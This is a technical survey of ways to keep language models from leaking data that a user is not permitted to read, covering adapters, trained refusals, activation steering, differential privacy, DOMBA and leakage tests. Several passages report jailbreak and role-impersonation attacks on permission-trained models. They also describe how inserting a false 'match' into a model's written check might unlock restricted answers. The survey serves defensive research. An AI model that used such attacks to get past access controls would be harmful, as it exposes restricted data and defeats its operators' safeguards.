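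Averaging the two adapters' output probabilities can't solve this. If one gives "30" a probability of 0.04 and the other gives it 0.06, no weighted average can exceed 0.06. The assistant may do better if it writes out its reasoning while the software updates the averaging weights. The payments adapter can then supply "queue 7", and the transaction-format adapter can continue from there.

Combining experts inside the model may also help. On nine multiple-choice benchmarks, the untuned FlexOlmo averaged 69.2, compared with 68.7 for the public model and 64.7 for the best expert trained on closed data. Together, the experts therefore add something that none adds alone, but the half-point gain over the public model is small, and these benchmarks don't test facts split between two collections.

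Union trains an adapter on both domains, so the adapter may learn the connection, but each such combination requires another training run. For a single question like Priya's, retrieval takes less compute. It can give the model both passages at once, and Priya is allowed to read both.

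## When restricted data stays in shared weights

A single model trained on every domain could answer Priya's question about refund requests without retrieving anything, because the same weights would have been trained on both the payments code and the transaction format. It would also be simpler to run than dozens of experts. Several groups therefore keep shared weights and try to limit what each user can get out of them. Some train or steer the model to withhold restricted material and report test results but no bound on leakage, while others prove a numerical bound.

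### Training a model to check permissions

One approach is to tell the model who is asking and train it to refuse when that person lacks permission. According to *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025), sudoLLM (Saha and colleagues, 2025) adds secret biases to the input that depend on the user's identity. The model learns to respond differently to different users.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Authorization*, make the model write out the permission check. Software puts the user's permission labels in the system prompt, a part of the input that the user can't edit directly. Before answering, the model writes three things:

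1. the permission that the question requires
2. the permissions that the user has
3. whether they match

After the check, the model answers or refuses. To teach this, Li and colleagues take a question with a known answer and make several training examples from it, each with different user labels. Suppose the question is "Above what amount does the company flag a transfer?" With Felix's labels, the target text is a successful check followed by "€9,000". With Priya's labels, or a visitor's single "public" label, it is a failed check followed by a refusal. Ordinary fine-tuning then makes the model more likely to produce these target texts.

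In tests of the method on three open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the fine-tuned models refused nearly all unauthorised requests. Their answers to authorised users were somewhat less accurate than those of models with ordinary fine-tuning. Llama 3.1 8B scored 67.8% instead of 68.2% on questions about hazardous knowledge, and 62.9% instead of 69.5% on a broader test with 57 subjects.

Li and colleagues also attacked the models with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's restrictions. When the user had permission for the wrong domain, the attacks succeeded at most 0.27% of the time. Visitors with only the public label got restricted answers more often from the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B: 6.54% of the time without any attack and 9.12% with the most effective one.

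In another experiment, the researchers inserted false statements into the check, such as a mismatch for a user who had permission. The refusal rate rose from 0% to 100%, so the answer depends on the written check. A company would also want to see the reverse experiment, with a false "match" inserted for a user without permission. If the model then answers just as reliably, an attacker only needs to get it to write that word.

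### Steering a model while it runs

As a model processes a text, each layer produces vectors called activations. Steering changes these vectors without changing the weights. In *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that the same question produces different activations depending on the user's role. Activations for the same role form a cluster, most clearly in the middle layers.

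They use a small set of labelled questions to compute each cluster's average, which they call an anchor. When a user asks a question, the software measures how far its activations are from the anchor for that user's role. If the distance is small, the model answers normally, and if it is very large, the system refuses. In between, the software changes the activation h to

h′ = h + α(c_p − h) − β Σ(c_j − h)

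Here c_p is the anchor for the user's role, and the sum runs over the anchors c_j for roles the user doesn't have. α sets how strongly the activation moves towards the permitted anchor, and β sets how strongly it moves away from the others. The defaults are α = 0.6 and β = 0.02. Suppose the activation h and the anchors are points on a line, with h at 4, Priya's permitted anchor at 0 and Felix's anchor at 6. The change is 0.6 × (0 − 4) − 0.02 × (6 − 4) = −2.44, which moves the activation to 1.56, much closer to Priya's anchor.

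Zhang and colleagues tested this on 11,000 synthetic questions about five company departments. They measured violations by how often terms restricted to other departments appeared in the output, which would miss an answer that conveys a secret in other words. With steering, the violation rate was between 0.5% and 0.9%, compared with 1.8% to 3.3% when the prompt simply stated the rules. In attacks where users pretended to have another role, steering reduced the success rate from about 29% to about 9%.

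In *PERMIT*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train the correction instead of computing it from averages. They found that changes in permission affect the activations mainly along a few directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, 13 of 3,584 dimensions accounted for 80% of the variation. Their method learns a small adjustment within such a subspace for each permission level and keeps the model's weights frozen.

Sun and colleagues tested their method on medical-system documents with four user roles and four permission levels per role. The better version leaked restricted information in 0.0% of cases with Llama 3.1 8B and 2.5% with Qwen2.5-7B. With the rules in the prompt, the rates were 9.0% and 42.2%. Adding prompts that claimed administrator privileges raised the leakage on Llama to 1.0%. They say they don't aim to provide formal security guarantees, and they recommend using the method alongside existing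 access control, not as a replacement for it.

The restricted text in this experiment was in the prompt, and Zhang and colleagues also left their models' weights unchanged. So neither experiment measured how well steering suppresses facts a model has memorised from restricted training data.

### Errors grow with longer policies

Klisura and colleagues tested permission checks on database queries. Users asked questions about a database, and the model had to write the corresponding query or refuse. Each user had one of four roles, which determined the tables and columns they could access. A simple program compared each query with the policy to find the correct decision.

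They compared a model that makes the decision in one step, a pipeline in which a second model checks the query, and a model fine-tuned on examples of permitted and forbidden requests. The first two used an OpenAI model, and the third was Mistral 7B. On the more complex of the two database collections, the rate of false permits depended on the length of the policy:

| Average policy length | One step | Second model checks | Fine-tuned model |
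|---|---|---|---|
| 2,700 characters | 12.8% | 5.5% | 8% |
| 8,000 characters | 22.8% | 17.3% | 20% |
| 22,700 characters | 19.2% | 33.0% | 40% |

The fine-tuned model had trained only on the simpler collection, which puts it at a disadvantage here. All the models are now old, and current ones may follow long policies more reliably. But the program that determined the correct decisions made no such errors, however long the policy was, so there is little reason to give this task to a model when the permissions are already machine-readable.

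Some smaller models wrote "Access Denied" but then produced the forbidden query. A test that looks only for the refusal phrase would count this as a success.

### Why these models don't satisfy the definition

Suppose the company uses Chain-of-Authorization to train a model on all its data. If the threshold in the fraud rules changes from €9,000 to €5,000, the shared weights change too. Felix gets a different answer, as he should. Priya usually gets a refusal, but whenever the model fails to refuse, her answer also depends on the threshold, which non-interference doesn't allow.

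A measured leakage rate of zero doesn't rule out leakage. The hazardous-knowledge test that Li and colleagues used has 732 questions. If a model leaks on none of them, its true leakage rate on similar questions could still plausibly be as high as 0.4%. An attacker can also try repeatedly, and if each attempt had an independent 0.27% chance of success, a thousand attempts would have a 93% chance of succeeding at least once.

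A model that refuses every question about fraud detection can still leak, because it learns which questions those are partly from the restricted documents. Priya could again learn about the fraud rules by noting which questions the model refuses. In Chain-of-Authorization, the written check also names the permission that the question requires. Hiding the check from users would help, but they would still see the refusal.

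Evaluations can also penalise a system that satisfies non-interference. When Li and colleagues compared their method with the separate adapters of Jayaraman and colleagues, they gave unauthorised users the public model or an adapter for the wrong domain, and treated a high score on restricted questions as a sign of leakage. But the hazardous-knowledge test is multiple choice, and a model can get some answers right by guessing or from public knowledge, without relying on restricted training data. Refusing every question on the test would lower the score without making the restricted data any safer.

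### The case for a single model

Researchers who build these systems keep the weights together partly because separate adapters take more resources as the number of permissions grows. On one dataset, Li and colleagues used a single model to handle all 1,234 permission labels. A company with one adapter per label would have to train, store and choose among 1,234 adapters.

A single model can also apply finer rules, such as giving two people different details when they ask the same question about the same record. In the medical tests of Sun and colleagues, each user's permission level determined which fields of a document they could learn about. To do this with separate experts, the company would have to split every document and put the parts in different domains.

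Zhang and colleagues add that a model's knowledge of a restricted subject is entangled with its general abilities, and they consider it nearly impossible to separate the two cleanly without making the model worse. This is a good argument against looking for the "fraud weights" in a model that has already trained on everything, but a much weaker one against designs that separate the data before training, which have nothing to untangle. Such designs lose some quality, though FlexOlmo came close to the quality of a jointly trained model.

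Trained refusals and steering are more useful as a second layer. If the company has already limited the weights and the prompt to data Priya may read, a failed refusal can't reveal restricted data. Steering could then keep an answer relevant to her role or withhold details she may read but probably shouldn't forward.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy gives a numerical bound instead of a test result. A randomised procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set of outputs S:

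Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Two datasets are usually neighbours if they differ in one example. The inequality applies in both directions because D and D′ can swap places. A small ε means no single example can change the probability of any output by much. δ allows a small additional difference and is usually far below one in a thousand.

ε also limits what an attacker can learn. Suppose Priya believes that a restricted example says either June or July, with equal probability. With δ = 0, her confidence in the right month after seeing the output can't exceed e^ε/(1 + e^ε):

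| ε | Highest possible confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 73.1% |
| 8 | 99.97% |

To train a model this way, engineers limit the size of each example's gradient and add random noise to the sum. In the earlier single-weight model, the payments example had a gradient of −4 and the fraud example −18. With a limit of 4, each contributes −4, so the sum is −8 with the fraud example and −4 without it. If the noise typically varies by 40 in either direction, an observer can hardly tell from the result whether the fraud example was included.

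#### When it equals non-interference

When ε = δ = 0, the inequality requires the probability for D to be at most the probability for D′, and vice versa, so the two are equal for every set of outputs. Wutschitz and colleagues' definition requires the same equality.

But the usual choice of neighbours makes this useless. If changing any single example can't affect the output, changing all of them one after another can't affect it either. The output then couldn't depend on any of the training data, including the payments code that Priya is allowed to read.

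To match non-interference, the company must define neighbours separately for each user. For Priya, two datasets are neighbours if they differ only in the data of one contributor whose data is closed to her. With ε = δ = 0, changing that contributor's data does not change the probabilities of her answers. Changing the data of such contributors one at a time can produce any dataset that agrees with the original on the data she can access, so her answers satisfy non-interference. The reverse also holds, because non-interference makes the probabilities equal for all such neighbours.

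This works only if each contributor's data is all open or all closed to Priya. Felix might have written both the transaction format, which she may read, and the fraud rules, which she may not. Treating all his data as closed keeps the transaction format from affecting her answers, while treating it all as open leaves the fraud rules unprotected. Treating each security domain as a contributor solves the problem, since everything in a domain has the same readers.

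#### Protecting a whole domain

A guarantee for single examples becomes much weaker when applied to a whole domain. Replacing all k examples in a domain takes k single-example changes. With δ = 0, each change multiplies the probability of an output by at most e^ε, so together they multiply it by at most e^(kε).

Tiwari and colleagues report that the Reddit forums they used as domains had between 3,000 and 900,000 examples. With ε = 0.1 for each example, the group bound is 0.1 × 3,000 = 300 for the smallest forum and 90,000 for the largest. Even the smallest forum's bound allows almost any change in probability, since e^300 is about 10^130. If δ is above zero, it grows as well, and for groups of this size it soon exceeds 1, so the inequality no longer limits the change in probability.

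In the one-weight example, noise of about 40 can hide a single contribution of −4, but 3,000 fraud examples that all push the weight in the same direction can change the sum by 12,000. The noise therefore would not hide a fact such as the €9,000 threshold, which may appear in hundreds of documents.

The bound of 300 is a worst case. The model may leak less, and a more careful calculation may give a lower number. The company could also reduce ε for each example to about 0.0003, which would give the smallest forum a bound of 1, but that would take far more noise. The studies of GPT-2 that Tiwari and colleagues cite found accuracy losses of 1% to 40% even with ε = 8 and protection for single examples only.

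Another drawback for the company is that differential privacy protects all the training data from all users. The noise that hides fraud examples from Priya also obscures the payments code, which she is allowed to read. Separate experts let her use that code in full.

#### Many small contributors

Differential privacy works better when many contributors each have little influence. Suppose a phone keyboard learns from ten million people, and each person's messages are a separate domain. Giving everyone an adapter the size of the ones Tiwari and colleagues used for GPT-2 would take about 280 terabytes, and most people would have too little text to train one well.

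The keyboard mainly needs to learn phrases that thousands of people use. Removing one person barely changes how common those phrases are, so moderate noise can hide that person's contribution while still letting the keyboard learn the phrases. Each person should count as a single contributor, however many messages they wrote. Tiwari and colleagues recommend differential privacy for cases like this.

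The coding assistant, by contrast, has few domains, each with a lot of data, and its users want specific facts from the domains they are allowed to read.

### ε-non-interference

Tiwari and colleagues also propose a definition that limits leakage from restricted domains while leaving accessible ones untouched. Let o and o′ be the outputs for the same query and policy after training on D and D′. The system satisfies ε-non-interference if, for every query, every set of outputs O, and every pair of datasets that agree on the accessible domains:

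e^−ε ≤ Pr[o ∈ O] / Pr[o′ ∈ O] ≤ e^ε

With ε = 0, the ratio must be exactly 1, which is strict non-interference. With ε = 0.1, the probability of any answer may change by a factor of at most about 1.1. The same bound applies even if someone replaces every restricted domain completely, whereas the bound in the usual form of differential privacy weakens as more records change.

The word-counting model shows how a system might achieve this. Trained on the accessible text alone, it gives June and July a probability of 0.5 each. Suppose the company combines it with a model trained on the restricted text, weighting them 90% and 10%. July's combined probability then lies between 0.45 and 0.55, whatever the restricted text contains. Changing that text can therefore change July's probability by a factor of at most 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, which corresponds to an ε of about 0.2.

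This simple mixture fails if the restricted text can introduce a new answer. The accessible text never mentions August, so its model gives August a probability of zero. If August is the only answer in the restricted text, the mixture gives it a probability of 0.1. No finite ε allows a change from zero to 0.1. The software would have to limit the increase for each word separately.

The definition covers the case in which the restricted domains are empty, so restricted data can make an answer at most e^ε times as likely as it would be without that data. In the example, suppose the accessible data gives "€9,000" a probability of one in a million. With ε = 1, the fraud rules can raise it to at most 2.7 in a million. To reach 50%, ε would have to be at least 13. A system with a small ε can therefore pick up slight preferences in style from restricted data, but it can't pass on a fact that the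 accessible data makes very unlikely. This is good for security, but it limits the gain in accuracy that Tiwari and colleagues hope for.

The bound also has to cover the whole answer. If each token has a bound of 0.2, an answer of 100 tokens has a bound of 20, which lets the answer's probability change by a factor of nearly 500 million. The bounds on several answers to the same user add up in the same way.

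Tiwari and colleagues leave the design of such a system to future work. They point out that two older methods, PATE and SubMix, use a special case of the definition, with a single restricted domain. Both combine the predictions of models trained on different parts of the data. DOMBA, a later system for data with access permissions, also combines such models but bounds a different quantity.

### DOMBA

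DOMBA, short for double model balancing (Segal, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025), trains two models on different halves of the data and combines them so that a token needs support from both. It does this because only one of the models should have learned a secret that appears in only one half.

Suppose the next token would reveal a secret. The model that trained on the secret gives it a probability of 0.9, and the other model gives it 0.001. An ordinary average would be about 0.45, so the secret would come out nearly half the time. The harmonic mean is much closer to the smaller number:

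2 × 0.9 × 0.001 / (0.9 + 0.001) ≈ 0.002

#### Giving users the benefit of their own data

With only these two models, the system would suppress everything specific to one half, including data the user may read. Segal and colleagues fix this with a second round of training. Suppose the payments code is in half A and the fraud rules are in half B. For the payments team, the company trains a copy of model B further on the payments code. Model A and the copy were then both trained on that code, so both support details from it. Of the two, only the copy was trained on the fraud rules, so the combination suppresses them.

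The company needs one such extra training run for each access level, and can store the result as an adapter. Every answer requires running two models. Segal and colleagues didn't test users who, like Priya, have several access levels, but they suggest combining DOMBA with Tiwari and colleagues' experts.

#### The exact formula

The value of 0.002 isn't yet a probability, because the harmonic means for all tokens must first be scaled up to add up to 1. This scaling can undo part of the protection. In the example, the first model gives all the other tokens a combined probability of 0.1, and the second gives them 0.999. If the models agree on the relative probabilities of those tokens, the harmonic means for those tokens add up to about 0.18. After scaling, the secret has a probability of 0.002/(0.18 + 0.002), or about 1.1%.

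DOMBA avoids this by averaging relative probabilities. It divides each token's probability by the geometric mean of that model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary:

r(t) = p(t) / geometric mean of all p

If r₁ and r₂ are the relative probabilities from the two models, the combined model gives token t the probability

p(t) = f(r₁(t), r₂(t)) / Σ f(r₁(t′), r₂(t′))

The sum runs over every token t′ in the vocabulary. The function f can be the harmonic mean, 2xy/(x + y), or the smaller of the two numbers. One unusually likely token lowers the probabilities of all the others, and in a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens it lowers the geometric mean by nearly the same factor. The two models therefore have nearly the same relative probabilities for everything except the secret. The secret's final probability is about 0.2% with the harmonic mean and 0.1% with the minimum, which is what the second model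 gave it.

#### The bound

Segal and colleagues measure leakage by exposure. The exposure of a token is its relative probability in the combined model divided by its relative probability in one of the two original models. They prove that, for both models and every token,

exposure ≤ λ × √A

λ is 2 for the harmonic mean and 1 for the minimum. A measures how much the models disagree. For each token, take r₁/r₂ or r₂/r₁, whichever is larger, and A is the geometric mean of these ratios over the vocabulary.

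The harmonic mean of two numbers is at most twice the smaller one, which explains λ. The factor √A limits the effect of scaling. In the example, the models' predictions differ strongly on only one token in 40,000, so A is about 1.0005 and the exposure is at most about 2. Segal and colleagues also show that no way of combining the models can guarantee an exposure below √A, so the minimum gives the best possible bound.

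A company can't set this bound in advance, as it could an ε, because A depends on the two trained models and the text so far. The bound also applies to only one token at a time. With the harmonic mean, the probability of a ten-token secret could rise by a factor of about 2 at each token, or about 1,000 in total. This is harmless if the second model gave the whole sequence a probability of one in a trillion, but not if the sequence was already fairly likely.

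#### Results

Segal and colleagues tested DOMBA on 10,829 recipes, with ten types of dish as access levels, and on 22,742 reviews of 50 films, with each film as a level. They used OpenAI's first GPT model, which has only 117 million parameters. A current model would already have been trained on text about many of the films, so its answers wouldn't show what it had learned from the test data.

The table gives the perplexity on new text from the user's own access level and the score of an attack that tries to distinguish real secrets, such as the names of cast members, from decoys. An attack score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A model trained only on data from the user's own level has no restricted data to attack.

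| Model | Perplexity, recipes | Perplexity, reviews | Attack score, recipes | Attack score, reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model trained on everything | 15.6 | 41.6 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| One model per access level | 27.9 | 54.2 | – | – |
| DOMBA, with the minimum | 16.9 | 42.5 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

DOMBA performs almost as well as the model trained on all the data, and much better than separate models, which were each trained on only a few hundred to about 2,000 texts. The attack still works slightly better than guessing, particularly on the reviews.

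Across all training lengths, the highest exposure that Segal and colleagues observed was 4.69 with their method, DOMBA, compared with 85,000 with SubMix and 13 billion with an ordinary average of the two models. They also planted random seven-word phrases in the training data, 30 times each. For the recipes, typically only about one in 23,000 phrases of the same length ranked higher than a planted phrase in the model trained on everything, compared with about one in seven with DOMBA.

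These are good results for a system that trains on all the data, but the model is tiny. Segal and colleagues expect the method to work with any model that predicts the next token, and the proof doesn't depend on the model's size. It's an open question how low A and the attack scores would be with a current model.

#### Secrets that appear in both halves

The protection depends on each secret being in only one half. The comment in the transaction format mentions the same €9,000 threshold as the fraud rules. If the company puts these two domains in different halves, both models learn the number. The combined model may then give it to Olga, who isn't allowed to read either document.

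To prevent this, the company has to put domains that share secrets in the same half. Segal and colleagues represent the shared secrets as a graph, with a line between any two access levels that have a secret in common. The company can divide the levels safely only if the graph has at least two unconnected parts, and the division is useful only if no part is too large.

They expect most organisations to meet this condition because documents cover different topics, but they haven't tested this. The expectation seems doubtful for many companies. Payments shares facts with fraud detection, fraud detection with legal, and legal with almost everyone. If one chain of shared secrets links all the domains, no safe division is possible. The company would also need to know where its secrets appear, which is harder than knowing who may read each file.

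#### Secrets with only a few possible values

Even with a perfect division, DOMBA can reveal a secret that the user could have guessed. The following example is original, not from Segal and colleagues. Priya asks for a launch month, and only half B contains the restricted launch plan. Model A gives June and July a probability of 0.4 each and other tokens the remaining 0.2. The planned month is June, so model B gives June 0.799 and July 0.001. Both models assign the same probabilities to the other tokens.

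With the minimum, June gets 0.4, July gets 0.001 and the others get 0.2 in total. After scaling, June has a probability of 67% and July 0.2%. If the month in the plan had been July, these two probabilities would be swapped. A single answer that names June or July therefore matches the plan 99.75% of the time.

This is consistent with the bound, because June's relative probability is almost the same as under model A, so its exposure is about 1. The secret leaks because model B can make the wrong month very unlikely, and the bound limits only how much a token's relative probability can rise. ε-non-interference limits both increases and decreases. Here, July is 400 times as likely under one plan as under the other, so ε would have to be at least 6.

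DOMBA is therefore better suited to passwords, names and long passages, which the other model would almost never produce by chance. It is a poor choice for protecting a yes-or-no decision or a date.

### Near access-freeness

Vyas, Kakade and Barak proposed a related definition for copyright in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023). They compare a model with a "safe" model that had no access to a particular copyrighted work. In one version of the definition, the model is near access-free if, for every protected work and every output y to a prompt x,

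p(y | x) ≤ 2^k × p_safe(y | x)

A small k means that access to the work makes no output much more likely than it would have been without it.

One of their methods also trains two models on separate halves of the data. Its combined probability is the smaller of the two models' probabilities, divided by the total Z of these smaller values:

p(y | x) = min(q₁(y | x), q₂(y | x)) / Z

If a work is in only one half, the other model is safe for that work. The smaller value can't exceed the safe model's probability, so the combined probability is at most 1/Z times the safe model's. Z is close to 1 if the models mostly agree and close to 0 if they rarely do.

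The method uses ordinary probabilities instead of relative ones, so a confident model has more influence than in DOMBA. In the earlier example, the two models give the secret probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001. If that single token is the whole output, the smaller of the two probabilities is 0.001 for the secret, and the smaller values for all other tokens add up to 0.1. The total is 0.101, so the secret gets 0.001/0.101, or about 1%. DOMBA with the minimum gives it about 0.1%. But near access-freeness can cover an entire output, while DOMBA's bound covers a single token.

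Both methods assume that protected material doesn't appear in both halves. Removing duplicates of a book or image largely meets this assumption for copyright, but it can miss company secrets, because the same fact can appear in documents that have no sentence in common.

Near access-freeness also limits only increases in probability. In the launch example, Z is 0.601, so access to the plan can make an answer at most 1.66 times as likely as it is under the safe model. The probability of June rises from 40% to 67%, which is within the limit, and Priya still learns the month. This is much less of a problem for copyright, which protects the wording of a work, not the facts in it. A copyright owner would be satisfied with a model that always gives the right month but reproduces none of the launch plan's sentences, while a company that wants to keep the date secret would not.

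## Testing a claim, and keeping it true when permissions change

A proof of non-interference describes a design, but a product also includes a tokenizer, data-cleaning scripts, tuning decisions and a server. Restricted data can reach an answer through any of them. To judge a claim, a reviewer should first inspect these routes, then rebuild the system with different restricted data and compare the answers, and finally try to extract restricted data. The running service needs a separate check, and some of the work has to be repeated whenever permissions change.

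### Tracing restricted data by inspection

The reviewer works backwards from Priya's answer. For every file, number or setting that helped to produce it, the reviewer asks whether different fraud rules could have changed that item. If they could, and that change could alter the answer even slightly, the system fails the strict definition.

The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, is easy to overlook. Many tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts from very short pieces and repeatedly joins the neighbouring pair that occurs most often until the vocabulary is full. Suppose a company trains a tokenizer on all its documents and has room for one more token. In the documents Priya may read, "re" and "fund" occur together 40 times, while in restricted documents about project Heron, "her" and "on" occur together 60 times. "Heron" takes the last place, so "refund" stays in two pieces.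 The payments expert then trains on text that is split differently than it would be without the Heron documents, and Priya's answers change.

The vocabulary also reveals the project's name to anyone who can read it. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the real example of the token "davidjl" in OpenAI's tokenizers, which comes from a Reddit user's data. According to *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026), rare tokens provide most of the evidence about which data a tokenizer was trained on, because common strings become tokens anyway. Proposed defences drop rare tokens or randomise the order of the joins, but neither meets the strict definition, because the vocabulary still depends on restricted text. Keeping the public model's tokenizer fixes the problem completely, and most companies that fine-tune already do this.

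Deduplication can also connect domains. Suppose the payments code and the fraud repository contain the same currency-conversion function, and a cleaning script keeps only the first copy it finds. If the script reads the fraud repository first, the payments expert never trains on that function. If Felix had written his copy differently, the script would have kept both, and the payments expert would have trained on its own. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) demonstrates that such filters create dependencies between different users' data, and that deduplication meant to improve privacy can make it worse. The company should remove duplicates only within each domain.

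The other items on the list break the definition in the same way if the company computes them from pooled data:

| Item | How restricted data reaches it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate and similar settings | Engineers pick the values that work best across all domains | Choose them on public data or separately for each domain |
| Stopping point | Training stops when results on a pooled sample stop improving | Take the sample from the domain in training |
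| Gate | It trains on all domains, or uses clusters formed from all of them | Score each permitted domain separately |
| Normalising constants | A total or average includes restricted domains | Exclude those domains before adding up |
| Retrieval index | Word counts or links between passages cover the whole corpus | Build counts and indexes per domain or per policy |
| Output filter | It blocks text that matches any training document | Compare only with documents the user may read |

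Shared settings, like those in the experiments of Jayaraman and colleagues, leak very little. Choosing one of ten learning rates can reveal at most log₂ 10 (about 3.3) bits about all the restricted data combined. A company may reasonably accept this leak, but it should then record the choice as declassification and not claim strict non-interference.

Output filters can leak much more. To protect privacy, many services block answers that repeat training data word for word. *Privacy Side Channels* found that such a filter can enable near-perfect membership inference, because a blocked answer confirms that the text was in the training data. If Priya's model never trained on restricted data, she doesn't need a filter to block it.

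### The swap test

Inspection depends on someone reading the code correctly. The swap test checks the definition directly, for one pair of datasets:

1. Build the system from the raw data. From Priya's account, record the next-token probabilities for a fixed list of prompts.
2. Replace the fraud rules and leave all other data as it was.
3. Rebuild everything, including the tokenizer, the cleaned data, the tuned settings and the indexes.
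4. Run the same prompts from Priya's account and compare the probabilities.

Reusing an old tokenizer or index in step 3 would hide the leaks that the test should find. The comparison should use probabilities because sampled answers can hide small changes.

The choice of replacement text also affects what the test can detect. Changing one digit in the fraud rules tests very little of the system. A much longer text can reveal a shared stream of random numbers, and a text that resembles the payments code is more likely to shift a gate or a cluster. A copy of a payments file tests the deduplication, and an empty domain tests the totals.

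The tester should also swap the payments code once and confirm that Priya's probabilities do change. If they don't, the test may be reading saved answers or querying the public model by mistake.

If training is reproducible, comparing files takes less work and is more thorough than comparing answers. After the swap, every file that Priya's answers depend on should be byte-for-byte identical. If they all are, and her software reads only those files, she gets the same answer to every possible prompt with either dataset. A company can run this check on a tiny model with a few documents each time someone edits the pipeline, since most mistakes will be in the code. If a file differs, the engineers also know where to look.

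#### When identical builds give different results

Two runs on the same data can differ because computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In ordinary double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Inside a model, such a difference occasionally changes which token is most likely, and the two texts diverge from there.

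Servers process several requests together in a batch, and the order of additions often depends on what other requests the server is handling. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the low-level GPU routines, called kernels, can give the same result every time for inputs of one shape, but the shape changes as other requests come and go. A server is batch-invariant if a request gets the same output regardless of which other requests are in its batch.

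Ordinary servers are far from this. *BlockLock* (2026) compared outputs across 1,316 configurations on a single GPU. With standard batching, the generated text agreed in only 52.59% of comparisons, and the model's 20 highest token scores agreed in 35.93%. A swap test on such a server would often find a difference even if restricted data had no effect.

Engineers now have several ways to make outputs reproducible. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab published batch-invariant kernels in September 2025, and that these produced identical outputs in 1,000 repeated runs. The kernels are slow in a busy service. In a test by *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed reproducible output cut the throughput of its whole batch by 56%. *LLM-42* instead generates text the fast way, verifies it, and rolls back when the check fails. *CoRun* (2026) keeps most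 of the fast kernels but pads the work to a fixed shape. In the *BlockLock* comparison, CoRun and two versions of BlockLock's method reached 100% agreement on both measures.

A reviewer can send one request at a time, since speed matters little in a test, but the outputs may still vary. *BlockLock* found that the open model Qwen3-8B could still give different outputs because PyTorch, the software running the model, had selected an attention kernel that didn't repeat its results exactly. The tester therefore has to fix the choice of kernels as well.

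The rebuild also needs reproducible training, which fewer tools support. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) credits only one of the schemes it lists for language models, RepDL, with training that repeats bit for bit.

If the tester can't repeat a build exactly, she can measure how much builds normally vary. Suppose she builds the system five times with the original fraud rules and five times with the replacement. There are 126 ways to divide the ten builds into two groups of five. If the restricted data has no effect, the real division has a 1 in 126 chance, or about 0.8%, of showing the largest difference between groups. If the real division does show the largest difference, she has good evidence of interference. This test suits the definition that averages over training runs, but it will miss any effect much smaller than the variation between builds.

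She also needs a measure of difference. The exposure measure that Segal and colleagues defined for DOMBA would work. It is 1 if nothing has changed, and it shows when a restricted name's probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million, which subtracting the probabilities would hardly show.

### Looking for leaks

A buyer usually can't rebuild a vendor's system. Leakage tests need less access, although the most useful ones still require the vendor's help.

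In one such test, the company plants random strings in the fraud rules before training and keeps similar strings out of all training data. The tester ranks all the strings by the probability that Priya's system gives them. If nothing leaks, a planted string is equally likely to land at any rank. It has a 1% chance of ranking in the top 10 of 1,000, and ten planted strings have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of all landing in the top half. The company should repeat some strings many times, because models memorise repeated text much more readily.

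Membership inference works with real documents. The company keeps a random part of the fraud documents out of training, and the tester uses Priya's account to try to tell which documents the model was trained on. The simplest attack scores each document by how well the model predicts it, on the assumption that the model predicts its training documents better than others. The reference attack also subtracts the document's score under the model before fine-tuning, so that easily predicted text isn't mistaken for training data. Testers usually report the AUC, the probability that a random training document gets a higher score than a random held-out one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

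If non-interference holds, the attack should score 0.5 from Priya's account, but a weak attack would score 0.5 even if it didn't hold. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) cites a survey in which many attacks did little better than guessing when the developers had removed duplicates from the pre-training data. The tester should therefore run the same attack from Felix's account, where the model did train on the fraud documents. If the attack can't identify them there, its failure from Priya's account is not evidence of non-interference.

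#### Access advantage

Jayaraman and colleagues propose a measure for auditors called access advantage. The auditor signs in as a user with access to one set of domains, Sᵤ, and asks a question about them. Then the auditor asks the same question as a user with a completely different set, Sᵥ. The system has an access advantage of α if

average of [relv(answer, Sᵤ) ⊖ relv(answer, Sᵥ)] ≥ α

Here relv is a score from 0 to 1 for how much the answer reflects the user's domains, and ⊖ is a suitable way of comparing two scores, such as subtraction. The average runs over questions and pairs of sets. Jayaraman and colleagues measure it in two ways:

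- The utility gap index (UGI) is the average absolute difference in answer quality between the two users.
- The domain distinguishability index (DDI) is the average success of membership inference in telling training data of the active domains from training data of other domains.

Higher values are better for both, unlike in the usual use of membership inference, because here the attack should succeed on data the user may read.

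They compared separate adapters with a model fine-tuned on all domains, whose prompts carried a tag such as "use domain 1". The table gives the DDI for Llama-3.1-8B with one active domain. The ranges cover five attacks, and the middle column is the share of active-domain documents that an attack identified while wrongly flagging 1% of the others:

| Dataset | Separate adapters, AUC | Separate adapters, share identified | Prompt tag, AUC |
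|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | 0.98–1.00 | 77–99% | 0.52–0.55 |
| GPQA | 0.95–1.00 | 45–100% | 0.54–0.57 |
| SimpleQA | 0.98–0.99 | 78–81% | 0.50–0.53 |
| RCV1 | 0.93–1.00 | 71–97% | 0.50 |
| PubMedQA | 0.77–1.00 | 10–98% | 0.50 |

The measure detects a system that ignores permissions. The model with the prompt tag scored close to 0.5 throughout, with a utility gap close to zero. With separate adapters, the gap in exactly correct answers reached about 0.50 on SimpleQA. Jayaraman and colleagues consider a gap above 0.2 on this measure enough to conclude that access control is working.

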